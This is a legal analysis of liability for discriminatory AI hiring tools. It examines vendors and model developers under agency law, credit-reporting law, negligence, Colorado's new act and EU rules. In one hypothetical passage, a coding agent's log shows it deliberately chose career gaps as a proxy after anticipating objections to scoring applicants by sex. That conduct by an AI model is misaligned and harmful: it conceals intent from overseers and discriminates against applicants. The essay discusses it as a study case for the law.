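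The test also makes a vendor's liability depend on how its customers use the product. Workday could be an agent of a firm whose recruiters follow every score but not of a firm that uses the same product and whose recruiters read every résumé. That would support Workday's argument that a court must examine each job separately. In 2025 Lin took a simpler approach. She asked whether the AI took part in the decision, and thought the plaintiffs could prove its overall effect however much weight each employer gave it. Her approach is easier to apply to a large group, but it could cover a vendor whose scores recruiters ignored, and applicants would then have trouble proving that the scores harmed them.

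Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The model's publisher has not agreed to act for the employers that use it and may not know who they are, so Chang concludes that the publisher is not their agent. A vendor that built a screening service on such a model could still be their agent, because employers would have delegated their screening to that vendor.

Chang's other example of a company that is not an agent comes from *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. The radio host Mark Walters sued over a ChatGPT response to a journalist that falsely described a lawsuit as accusing him of embezzlement. The journalist realised within about an hour and a half that the response was false. In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. In Chang's analysis, the journalist chose the question and judged the answer, so OpenAI had not taken over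 its user's decision.

The comparison is helpful but proves little about employment law. *Walters* is a state trial court's decision on defamation, and Chang, not the court, draws the lesson about agency. The journalist also checked the answer, so the comparison leaves open how the test should treat a recruiter who runs a model's code without reading it.

Vendors may object that this liability would cripple the software business. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have operated under similar liability for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. The second reply is weaker, because a court could refuse to let a vendor pass the whole cost to its customers, just as the court in *Niles Bolton* refused to let an apartment company pass on all of its costs.

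### A route through credit-reporting law

Applicants may be able to sue a vendor without proving that it was anyone's agent. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, the plaintiffs sued under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. They accuse Eightfold, which sells hiring software, of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. According to HR Dive, they allege that the company gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked people by their "likelihood of success".

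The federal act covers reports used in hiring as well as credit scores. An employer that obtains such a report from an outside agency must get the applicant's written permission and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can also dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs therefore do not need to show that the rankings disadvantaged a protected group, but they must persuade the court that Eightfold's rankings are reports that the act regulates.

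Chang connects the plaintiffs' choice of credit-reporting law to how much the software decides, because Eightfold's software makes recommendations to recruiters and does not reject anyone itself. That may be part of the reason, but Lin included HiredScore's recommendation features in the *Mobley* collective, so an agency claim against Eightfold would have had some chance. Under credit-reporting law, the plaintiffs also don't have to search for age, race or sex data, which has caused so much trouble in *Mobley*.

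This route does more to inform applicants than to ensure equal treatment. An applicant who received her report might discover that a career gap had lowered her ranking, and most rejected applicants never learn that much. But the act does not forbid a vendor to use the gap if the information is accurate and everyone follows the procedures. The act is also unlikely to help someone rejected by a recruiter's home-made script, because an employer that scores applicants itself from their applications has not obtained a report from anyone.

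## The view that the model's developer owes duties too

Some legal scholars and civil-rights groups think the developer of a general-purpose model should share responsibility for discriminatory hiring code the model writes, even if the developer didn't intend to disadvantage anyone. When a recruiter gets a screening script from such a model, no vendor is responsible for the script, so a rejected applicant can normally sue only the employer. Supporters of shared responsibility argue that the developer trained the model, earns money from the service and could check for discriminatory rules across a huge number of answers, while an employer may see only one script and fifty applicants.

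### One habit, many employers

Suppose 1,000 firms ask the same model for a ranking script, and the model tends to write scripts that deduct points for career gaps. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

A woman with an eight-month gap applies to ten of these firms, each of which has a 60% chance of rejecting her. If the firms judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is:

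$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of an interview at each of ten firms. If the firms decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 165. If they all apply the same rule to the same facts, they reach the same answer, and the chance is 60%. She can expect four interviews on average in either case, and each firm's selection rates may also be the same, so a court that examines one employer at a time would not notice a difference. But far more people get no interviews at all under the shared rule. This would be a problem even if the rule were merely silly, because an applicant who meets one employer with an odd rule can normally try another. If the rule also disadvantages women, they make up more of the applicants whom every firm rejects.

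Sharing a hiring algorithm can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that can use the same algorithm, and finds conditions under which they hire weaker people than if each had used its own, less accurate method. If both firms use one ranking, a good candidate ranked too low is at a disadvantage at both, but with separate rankings the second firm may spot someone the first one missed.

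Later work is less pessimistic. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is at most modest if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the common technology. It also finds that a shared score works very well if it averages many independent estimates of each candidate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms all make the same interview decision about each applicant if they all interview the top scorers, but results improve drastically when firms use the scores strategically.

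These replies concern the welfare of the whole market, which can be high even when the same women keep being turned down. Strategic hiring also depends on firms knowing that they share an algorithm, but two recruiters who each asked a chatbot for a script have no reason to suspect that they do.

The monoculture argument has a different weakness when it comes to code. Firms whose scripts were written by the same model don't share a single ranking, because their spreadsheets have different columns, their recruiters word the request differently, and the model's answers vary, as they did for Piantadosi. One firm may deduct ten points for a gap and another three. Applicants' rejections would therefore be correlated but not identical, and the harm would be smaller than if every firm had bought the same screening product.

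### Testing once for everyone

A developer can find rare flaws by repeating a request many times. Suppose its model penalises career gaps in 2% of ranking scripts. A recruiter who asks once will probably not see the penalty, and one who does cannot tell whether it is unusual. If the developer asks 500 times, the chance of missing it is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Testing by the developer could also be cheaper. If 1,000 firms each spent $500 checking for the same flaw, they would spend $500,000 in total, and most would find nothing.

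The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* argues that disparate-impact liability gives AI developers the right incentive to test for discriminatory results and adjust their training data and models. In employment law, however, that incentive reaches the developer of a general-purpose model only indirectly, because Title VII's disparate-impact provision applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and their agents. The developer would have that incentive only if customers complained or left, and a recruiter who hasn't noticed the deduction won't do either.

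Central testing can also miss discrimination. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which popular tests would pass a system that discriminates. A developer might test its model with a spreadsheet of experience and skills, and never see how it handles a column for parental leave.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give a more basic reason for caution. What counts as fair depends on the setting, and a general-purpose model is used in many settings. Researchers also know little about how development choices affect fairness later. They therefore decline to set required outcomes, such as selection rates within 80% of each other. They ask model providers to study how their development decisions affect fairness and to disclose whom they serve, or at least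 to release enough information for outside researchers to do such studies. Deployers would test their own systems and disclose information about their users.

A duty to investigate and disclose is easier to defend than a duty to guarantee fair results, though it does not compensate a woman whom the gap script has already rejected. The argument from context is also much stronger for some scripts than for others. A developer cannot know whether recent experience matters for a particular job, but it can know that a script shouldn't add five points for being male, whatever the job.

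### The case for joint liability

Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues go further in *Generative Discrimination* (2024) and would make developers pay. They write about EU law, under which the organisation that deploys an AI system is typically liable for its discriminatory output, whether or not anyone was at fault. They support this because they think whoever benefits from a tool should also bear the costs.

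Hacker and colleagues then apply the same principle to the developer. The developer earns money from sales and licences, and may use customers' activity to train its model further. It has often also caused the problem, for instance through biased training data or skewed feedback. They would therefore make the employer and the developer jointly and severally liable. An applicant could claim the full amount from either, and whichever paid could recover a share from the other. If a court awarded €20,000 and attributed a quarter of the fault to the developer, an employer that had paid the applicant could claim €5,000 back.

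The chapter would let the companies divide the cost by contract or, alternatively, by fault. Relying on contracts is a weakness because developers write the standard terms. Under an indemnity like OpenAI's, a developer could pay the applicant and then recover the money from the employer. Joint liability would still help an applicant whose employer had gone bankrupt, but a developer that could pass on the cost would have little financial reason to improve its model.

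The chapter deals mainly with insulting output and models that, for example, mostly mention men when discussing well-paid jobs. Its argument about causation fits some hiring scripts better than others. If a recruiter asks for a ranking and gets the bonus script, the preference for men comes from the model. In the trained script, the model chose the columns, but the bias came from the employer's records. If a user insists on a ranking by race, the user is the main cause, although the developer could still have built the model to refuse.

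German law has a narrower precedent. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine operator could be liable for autocomplete suggestions that violate a person's rights if it fails to take reasonable measures once it knows about them. Hacker and colleagues think courts could treat language models similarly. The ruling protects identifiable people, and the gap script names nobody, but lawmakers could still make developers liable for problems they have been notified about. A developer that did nothing for a year after receiving evidence that its model gives men extra points would be much harder to excuse than one that had just learned of the problem.

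### Judging a program that has no intentions

Discrimination law often depends on intention, which is a problem when neither the developer nor the recruiter chose the rule. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could therefore use AI to escape liability. They suggest that the law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could disregard intention and base liability on whether the people who designed, trained or used the program took reasonable care. Under either approach, the liability falls on people and companies.

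Their main example is defamation. A designer should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the model, update it as new problems appear and warn users of elevated risks. A warning does not excuse a careless design, and the designer must also plan for foreseeable misuse. Where several companies build a system together, each one's duty depends on its role. A user who asks for damaging material must also take reasonable steps to check it before publishing it, because models often produce false statements.

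Ayres and Balkin do not discuss discrimination, but the standard of reasonable care is easy to apply to it. A developer would have to test what its model does when asked to rank job applicants, and a recruiter would have to check the script before using it on applicants. Judging each by what they reasonably should have done removes the need to look for a motive that neither may have had.

Presumed intention is harder to fit into American discrimination law. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans, nearly all of them men, for state jobs. The Supreme Court held that the law was unconstitutional sex discrimination only if the state had acted at least partly *because of* its effect on women, and that foreseeing the effect was not enough. Courts use similar reasoning in disparate-treatment cases. If they presumed that the gap script's foreseeable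 effect on women was intended, they would turn an ordinary disparate-impact claim into a claim of intentional discrimination and blur a distinction that Congress wrote into Title VII. The presumption is easier to accept for the bonus script, which favours men on its face.

Even then, the presumption would mostly help an applicant sue the employer that used the script. To sue the developer, she would still need a law that applies to it.

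### A coding assistant and the law of agency

Title VII covers an employer's agents, and Judge Lin relied on that to keep Workday in the *Mobley* case. A coding assistant looks much less like an agent because it gives the recruiter a script that runs on the employer's own computer. Chang asks which actor holds the power to decide, and here the recruiter can still edit the script or throw it away.

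An applicant could reply that the recruiter left an important part of the decision to the model. Unlike the employer in Lin's spreadsheet example, the recruiter set no criteria, and the model chose the columns, weights and penalty. This is a good argument about delegation, but it does not show that the developer agreed to act for the employer. A company that answers a request for Python code has not taken on the job of screening anyone's applicants, and it may not know whether the applicants are real.

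Chang's September 2026 essay on vendor liability under Title VII cites no decision holding a model developer liable for discriminatory code. The closest case it cites against a model developer is *Walters*, a defamation suit that OpenAI won.

### Aiding an employer's discrimination

An applicant might instead accuse the developer of helping the employer to discriminate. Title VII has no rule against aiding discrimination, and in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994) the Supreme Court refused to presume liability for aiding a violation when a federal statute doesn't mention it. Some states, including Connecticut and California, do ban aiding discrimination.

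A company can break a rule against aiding discriminatory hiring even if it isn't the employer. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), a newspaper printed job advertisements in columns headed "Male Interest" and "Female Interest". A city ordinance forbade anyone to aid unlawful hiring practices, and the Supreme Court upheld an order against the columns. However, the newspaper knew how it had arranged the advertisements, while a model's developer may not know what hiring code the model writes for a user.

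A model developer usually knows less about its customers' plans, and that can matter in court. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under a federal terrorism statute, the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub argued that social-media companies had aided the Islamic State by letting its supporters use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies offered those services to everyone and had at most a distant relationship with the attackers. A developer would cite that decision, though state courts need not follow it when they apply their own discrimination laws.

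The comparison is imperfect because the social-media companies carried what other people wrote, while a model writes the discriminatory rule itself. An employee who asks for a ranking by race also reveals the unlawful purpose. Usually nobody at the developer will have read the request, so a court would have to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. An aiding claim against the developer would be far stronger if its staff had reviewed such conversations and left the account open. The claim looks weak if a recruiter innocently asks for a ranking, because the developer had no sign that anyone meant to discriminate.

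### Negligence and American product liability

Negligence does not require an intention to discriminate. The applicant would argue that a careful developer would have caught the rule before the employer used it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers of autonomous AI should not escape liability for personal injuries just because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. Here the path is not new, since Piantadosi's scientist function drew wide attention in 2022 and any developer can predict that some recruiters will run code they haven't read.

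A rejected applicant loses wages, or a chance to earn them, which makes it hard to establish that the developer owed her a duty of care. The general rule that Ayres and Balkin cite imposes that duty on people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern general-purpose models, also describes tort law as a means of governing serious risks of physical injury. American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a special relationship, and the applicant has probably never dealt with the developer.

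Product liability has the same limit. A product's design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative. For the bonus script, the applicant could propose a model that leaves sex out of a hiring score unless someone asks for it, if developers can reliably build one. But product liability law compensates for personal injury and property damage, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's death, so it gives little help to someone who lost an interview.

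The argument for a developer's duty could still be right despite these gaps, but its supporters mostly need new legislation, because judges would have to extend negligence law a long way to cover a lost job.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, who can be liable without having been careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. If a claimant shows that a defect is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, courts must presume the defect, although the developer may rebut the presumption. The developer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract.

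All this would help a rejected applicant, but the directive excludes her main complaint, discrimination. Article 6 allows compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Recital 24, in the explanatory preamble, lists discrimination among the types of damage that "should not by themselves trigger liability".

The words "by themselves" leave room for a narrow claim. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so an applicant who became ill after discriminatory rejections could try to claim for the illness. She would need to show that the model lacked the safety she was entitled to expect and that this made her ill. Under Recital 13, however, the "mere source code of software" is information and not a product. Source code is what the recruiter gets from the model, so her claim would probably have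 to concern a defect in the model itself.

The directive does not affect other kinds of liability, so European lawmakers could still adopt the joint liability that Hacker and colleagues want as part of discrimination law. The European Commission came closer to this in 2022, when it proposed easing the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI and gave discriminatory recruitment as an example, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap either. According to *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025), the Act's provisions on discrimination and those on generative AI barely overlap.

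### Speech and platform immunity

A developer facing one of these claims in the United States might argue that its model's output is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. A free-speech defence also failed in *Pittsburgh Press*, because the advertisements were part of illegal hiring. Ayres and Balkin add that the law protects some careless speakers so that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence people, and that a program cannot feel such fear. The company that owns the program can, however, and it might respond to liability by refusing harmless requests, including a student's request for an example of biased code. That would be a real drawback, and a reason to tie liability to reasonable care instead of punishing every bad answer.

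Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it does not protect a company that helped create the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to a housing website for requiring its users to state their sex and sexual orientation. A model that adds a career-gap penalty that the user did not request contributes far more than that website did, so the defence looks weak. It would be somewhat stronger if the user had dictated the rule and the model had only translated it into Python.

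### When the model also runs the ranking

A coding agent uses a general-purpose model to carry out a series of steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. The recruiter could give one access to a folder of applications and a mailbox, and tell it to invite the best 20 people and reject the rest. It might write the gap script, run it and email 180 rejections before anybody at the firm looked at the code.

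The word "agent" has a different meaning in law. Under the Restatement of Agency, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it, so the software cannot be the employer's legal agent, though the company that operates it might be.

| What the model does | What the recruiter still does | Is the developer the employer's legal agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a script | Decides whether to run it | Probably not |
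| Writes and runs a script on the developer's computers, then returns a ranking | Decides whom to interview | Arguable, if recruiters almost always follow the ranking |
| Does the same and sends the rejections | Nothing until applicants have heard | More plausible, if the developer agreed to do the work |
| Does all of this as an open-weight model on the employer's computers | Nothing until applicants have heard | No, on Chang's account |

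In the third case the employer has delegated the whole decision, much as Mobley says Workday's customers did. The employer's control would also be easier to prove than in *Mobley*, because a recruiter can interrupt a coding agent, tell it to ignore career gaps, or open the script and read the rule, while Workday's customers may never see how its software scores people.

Consent is the harder element to prove. Unlike Workday, the developer of a coding agent sells help with almost any task done on a computer, and its terms may forbid customers from letting the agent make hiring decisions. Under the Restatement, performing the work can count as agreeing to do it, and an applicant would argue that the developer's computers performed the screening. The developer would answer that a customer had used those computers without telling it why. A court might well side with the developer if it had banned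 such use and enforced the ban, but with the applicant if the developer had advertised its agent to recruiters.

Coding agents also give reason to question the assumption that AI has no intentions, which Ayres and Balkin limited to the systems of 2024. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which autonomous systems persisted in their goals and developed strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. Suppose a coding agent's log showed that it had considered scoring applicants by sex, expected someone to object, and used career gaps instead. A court could treat that as evidence of disparate treatment, even though the script alone would look neutral. The court would still have to decide whether to attribute the intention to the employer,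 which set the agent to work, or to the developer, which trained it.

The log also weakens one of the developer's best excuses, that it cannot tell what a customer did with a script. If the coding agent runs on the developer's computers, the developer may hold the script, the scores and the rejection emails. It could look for rankings that use protected traits and block them before the emails go out. But that would require monitoring its customers' work and processing the personal data of applicants who may never have heard of the developer.

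## The view that responsibility should follow intended use

A developer can catch discriminatory rankings made with its model only by watching what its customers do. Lawmakers in Colorado and the European Union have mostly avoided requiring that, and instead tie many of a company's duties to the purpose for which it builds or sells a system. On this view, a company that sells software for screening applicants owes duties to the employers who buy it. If an employer uses a model offered for general work to screen applicants, most of the responsibility moves to the employer.

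Tying responsibility to intended use lets companies know their duties in advance. A vendor of hiring software can test it on applications and write instructions for recruiters, but no model developer could write instructions for every decision someone might base on its model's answers. The weakness is that developers largely define their own intended uses, so they can avoid duties by forbidding, on paper, the uses that would create them.

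### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a written risk-management policy and an impact assessment for each system. According to Arnold & Porter, industry criticism and failed attempts to amend the act led lawmakers to postpone it from February to June 2026. They repealed it in May, before it took effect.

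Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk policy and the impact assessment. Developers must document their products, deployers must tell people about automated decisions, and existing state law determines what counts as discrimination. Under the act, "developer" means anyone who makes or sells the technology it covers.

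### Whether a home-made script counts

The act covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. All three scripts do this. The Illinois definition requires a system to infer something, but Colorado's covers a script that only adds and subtracts points. FPF's *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), a letter from a privacy think tank, points out that the act takes no account of how much independent judgement a tool exercises. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the act does not exempt small firms. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January, exempt most small businesses.

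The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. Scores clearly meet this test if a recruiter interviews the 20 highest scorers, but may not if the recruiter reads all 200 applications and glances at the scores.

The state attorney general is writing rules on this point. The October draft presumes that the output influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and made a decision consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this covers a reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair, but the draft lets an employer rebut the presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information.

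Crenshaw also asks the state to confirm that the act doesn't cover "if-then" cutoff rules, because they involve no discretion. The gap script's deduction is an if-then rule, but Crenshaw's request concerns criteria that people set in advance, and here the model chose the six months and the ten points. If the state exempted every if-then rule regardless of who wrote it, the bonus script would be exempt too.

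An employer may be able to avoid the act more easily by using a spreadsheet. The act exempts spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning or large language models. If the recruiter asked the model for a spreadsheet formula instead of a Python script, the formula would deduct the same ten points and run without the model. The employer could argue that the recruiter analyses the sheet by looking through the sorted names. An applicant could answer that a spreadsheet uses a language model if one wrote its formula. Connecticut's narrower exemption for spreadsheets avoids most of this argument.

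### A deployer without a developer

An employer that runs the gap script on applicants is a deployer. It is not a developer, because the act excludes a company that develops a tool for internal use and does not make it available to others for such decisions. A freelancer who sold the employer the script would be a developer.

As a deployer, the employer must announce that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the script's role in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. That person must have the power to change the result and must not simply default to the score.

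Under these duties, a rejected applicant could learn much more than she would today. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the employer to give the main reasons specifically and would not let it cite "internal standards". A woman rejected by the gap script would learn that her time out of work had counted against her. If the spreadsheet recorded her five-month gap as nine months, she could have the error corrected. If the figure was right, she could not demand a better score, because the act gives no right to correct scores.

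An honest explanation of the bonus script would reveal sex discrimination, so an employer that took the duty seriously would probably find the extra points while writing the explanation. But the act does not require anyone to test a script before using it. An employer that buys a screening product is told about its known limitations and the kinds of data behind it, and receives instructions for monitoring it. Under the act, the recruiter's employer receives none of this, because its script has no developer unless the company behind the model counts as one.

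Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The act gives applicants no new right to sue, but they can still use the state's existing discrimination law.

### The exemption for chatbots with a usage policy

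A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may and may not do with its model. Colorado's act makes such a policy legally important. It exempts technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content, on two conditions:

1. The technology is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, which includes hiring.
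2. A usage policy prohibits using the generated content in such a decision.

A coding assistant fits the general description because people talk to it in ordinary language and it generates code. The recruiter counts as a consumer if the act's provision that consumers include employees applies here.

The second condition is stricter than the similar exemption in the 2024 act, which required only a policy against generating discriminatory or harmful content. The new act requires the developer to prohibit the use itself. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. A recruiter who reviewed the model's ranking would not have broken that rule, so a policy worded this way does not seem to meet the condition.

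The first condition is ambiguous because the act does not identify the "person" whose intention matters. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the exemption as covering chatbots not presented or intended for such decisions. A general assistant meets the condition if only the developer's intention counts, but if the customer's counts too, the exemption no longer applies once a recruiter who intends to rank applicants asks the assistant for help.

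For the three scripts, the answer hardly matters to the employer. The recruiter pasted in column headings, so the assistant may never have processed any applicant's data. The scripts are separate technology, and the assistant's exemption does not cover them.

The exemption matters much more if the recruiter pastes in 200 résumés and asks the chatbot to rank them. If the chatbot is exempt, it is not automated decision-making technology under the act. The employer would then owe the applicants no notice or explanation, because the developer had forbidden a use that the employer made of it anyway. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted applicants to lose their rights this way. Courts could avoid this result by counting the employer's intention under the first condition, and the phrase "by a person" is broad enough to allow that.

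### Components and actual knowledge

A company can also be a developer if it makes a component designed, marketed or intended for use in a covered tool. The act excludes a company whose component is used in such a tool without the company's "actual knowledge". This standard is lower than the reasonable care that negligence law would require, because it protects a company that should have known but did not.

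The developer of the recruiter's model probably doesn't need this protection. The script runs without the model, so the model is not a component of it. An applicant could argue that the code itself is the component, but the developer did not design or market that code for hiring, and normally doesn't know that the recruiter ran it.

The rule matters more when a vendor builds a screening product on someone else's model. A model developer that signed a contract with the vendor for that purpose would know about the product and would have intended its model for hiring, so it would be a developer under the act. The model developer's status is less clear when the vendor simply opens an ordinary account. In June 2026, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public, in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts*, which facts should show that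 a component was designed, marketed or intended for a covered tool.

The August draft rules would require a "midstream developer", a company that builds its product on someone else's covered technology, to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. Their example is a company that sells an application built on other firms' language models. But a model developer outside the act does not have to write that documentation, so the midstream developer may have nothing to pass on. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the department also asked how to divide duties between an employer and a vendor that runs the tool on the employer's behalf.

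Even a model company that legally counts as a developer must provide documentation only for tools marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed for such decisions. A later provision extends the duties to a developer that "becomes aware" its tool is being used for such decisions, but only if that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. A developer that learns customers are breaking its usage policy therefore does not take on these duties.

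### Dividing the fault

Section 6-1-1707 of the act, which covers liability, follows the same principle. A developer or deployer may be liable under state discrimination law for a decision influenced by covered technology, and the court must divide fault between them. But a developer is liable only to the extent that the employer used the technology as the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Like Connecticut, Colorado provides that using such a tool is no defence for the employer.

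Suppose a vendor's screening product deducts points for career gaps by default, the employer leaves the setting on, and a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000. If the court assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor, the vendor owes $70,000 and the employer owes $30,000. The act does not let the applicant collect the full amount from either company unless existing law already does. If the vendor is bankrupt, she may lose most of her award, a risk that joint liability would remove.

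Under the act, the employer bears all of the fault for the home-made gap script, because no vendor sold the tool and the model developer did not offer its model for this use. This is reasonable if the employer knew it was using a general-purpose model outside its intended use. It is less satisfying for the bonus script, where the preference for men came from the model.

A court dividing fault also needs to know what each company knew. FPF argues that developers would have to share the results of tests comparing demographic groups, while the act requires only general statements about known risks and limitations. FPF suggests that the rules could define "known risks" broadly enough to include those results.

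The act bans indemnities for a company's own discrimination, but a developer that has met its documentation duties may keep an indemnity for uses it did not intend. Under terms like OpenAI's of December 2024, such a developer could pass the cost of an unintended use in hiring to the employer. Either company can also insure itself.

### The xAI lawsuit and the federal objections

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general over the 2024 act. It argued that the act violated free speech by requiring developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

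The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government argued that employers would adjust their systems by race and sex to remove disparities. The Office of Legal Counsel made much the same argument against disparate-impact liability in June.

Much of xAI's lawsuit concerns the duty of care and the exemption for diversity, neither of which is in the new act. xAI could still argue that requiring documentation forces developers to speak, or that liability pushes them to change what their models produce. The court has allowed for an amended complaint.

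The suit has nevertheless delayed enforcement of the new act. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that stops the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations of the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session. It covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request, and the docket showed no ruling in mid-November. So although the act takes effect on 1 January, an employer that ignores its notice duties that month is unlikely to be fined. The order binds only the attorney general, so applicants can still sue for discrimination.

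The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objects to both Colorado acts. In a proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026, it said the 2024 act required companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. It said the new act "poses many of the same concerns" because liability puts pressure on developers to alter their models' outputs. Arnold & Porter report that the FTC thinks section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, may override the Colorado law. The agency took comments on the proposal until 31 July. Even a final policy statement would not bind a court deciding whether federal law overrides state law.

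The FTC's concern is weak for general-purpose models. Colorado excuses their developers from liability for uses they did not intend, so the pressure falls mainly on vendors of hiring tools. A vendor can also avoid deceiving customers by telling them what it changed in its product. The conflict is most plausible for something like the trained script, where removing sex as an input might make the predictions match past decisions less closely. But *Manhart* already forbids employers from using sex in this way, however accurate the predictions are.

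### How the EU AI Act treats hiring tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also starts from intended use. It classifies as high-risk AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A system that does only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, and scoring applicants on their careers normally counts as profiling.

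Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. The employer, as deployer, must follow the system's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is in use.

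These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. EU discrimination law covers all three scripts in the meantime. The Act's separate duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025.

### Rules that no person wrote

The AI Act covers a script only if it is an "AI system", which must infer from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12 of the preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". If the recruiter had thought of the gap rule and typed it herself, the script would not be an AI system.

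When a general-purpose model chooses the six months and the ten points, no natural person has defined the rule, so the gap script appears to fall outside the exclusion for rules defined solely by natural persons. To be an AI system, the script must still meet the definition, which requires inference, and once written it only compares a number with six and subtracts ten.

As under the Illinois law, an applicant could argue that the inference happened earlier, when the model wrote the rule. The definition does not explicitly require a system to infer anew for each person, and many machine-learning systems also fix their rules before anyone uses them. But this reading would treat two identical scripts differently under the law depending on whether a person or a model wrote them. It would also be unclear whether a recruiter who read the model's rule, changed ten points to eight and approved it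 had "defined" it.

The Act's text allows the script to be classed as either an AI system or ordinary software. Treating it as an AI system would serve the Act's purpose better if nobody had examined the rule, because the duties to test and document would do the most good then. A court that looked only at the finished program would probably treat it as ordinary software.

The trained script is more likely to count as an AI system because it learns its weights from data. Even that is uncertain, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 list logistic regression among the established methods that can fall outside the definition because they do not go beyond basic data processing. But the guidelines are not binding, and a program that estimates each applicant's chance of being hired looks much more like the Act's examples of high-risk systems than routine data processing.

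If a script does count, the employer is in a very different position from one in Colorado. The AI Act has no general exception for tools that a company builds for itself. An employer that puts such a tool into use for its own purposes is its provider as well as its deployer. It would then need technical documentation and a conformity assessment, even for a script that a recruiter made in an afternoon.

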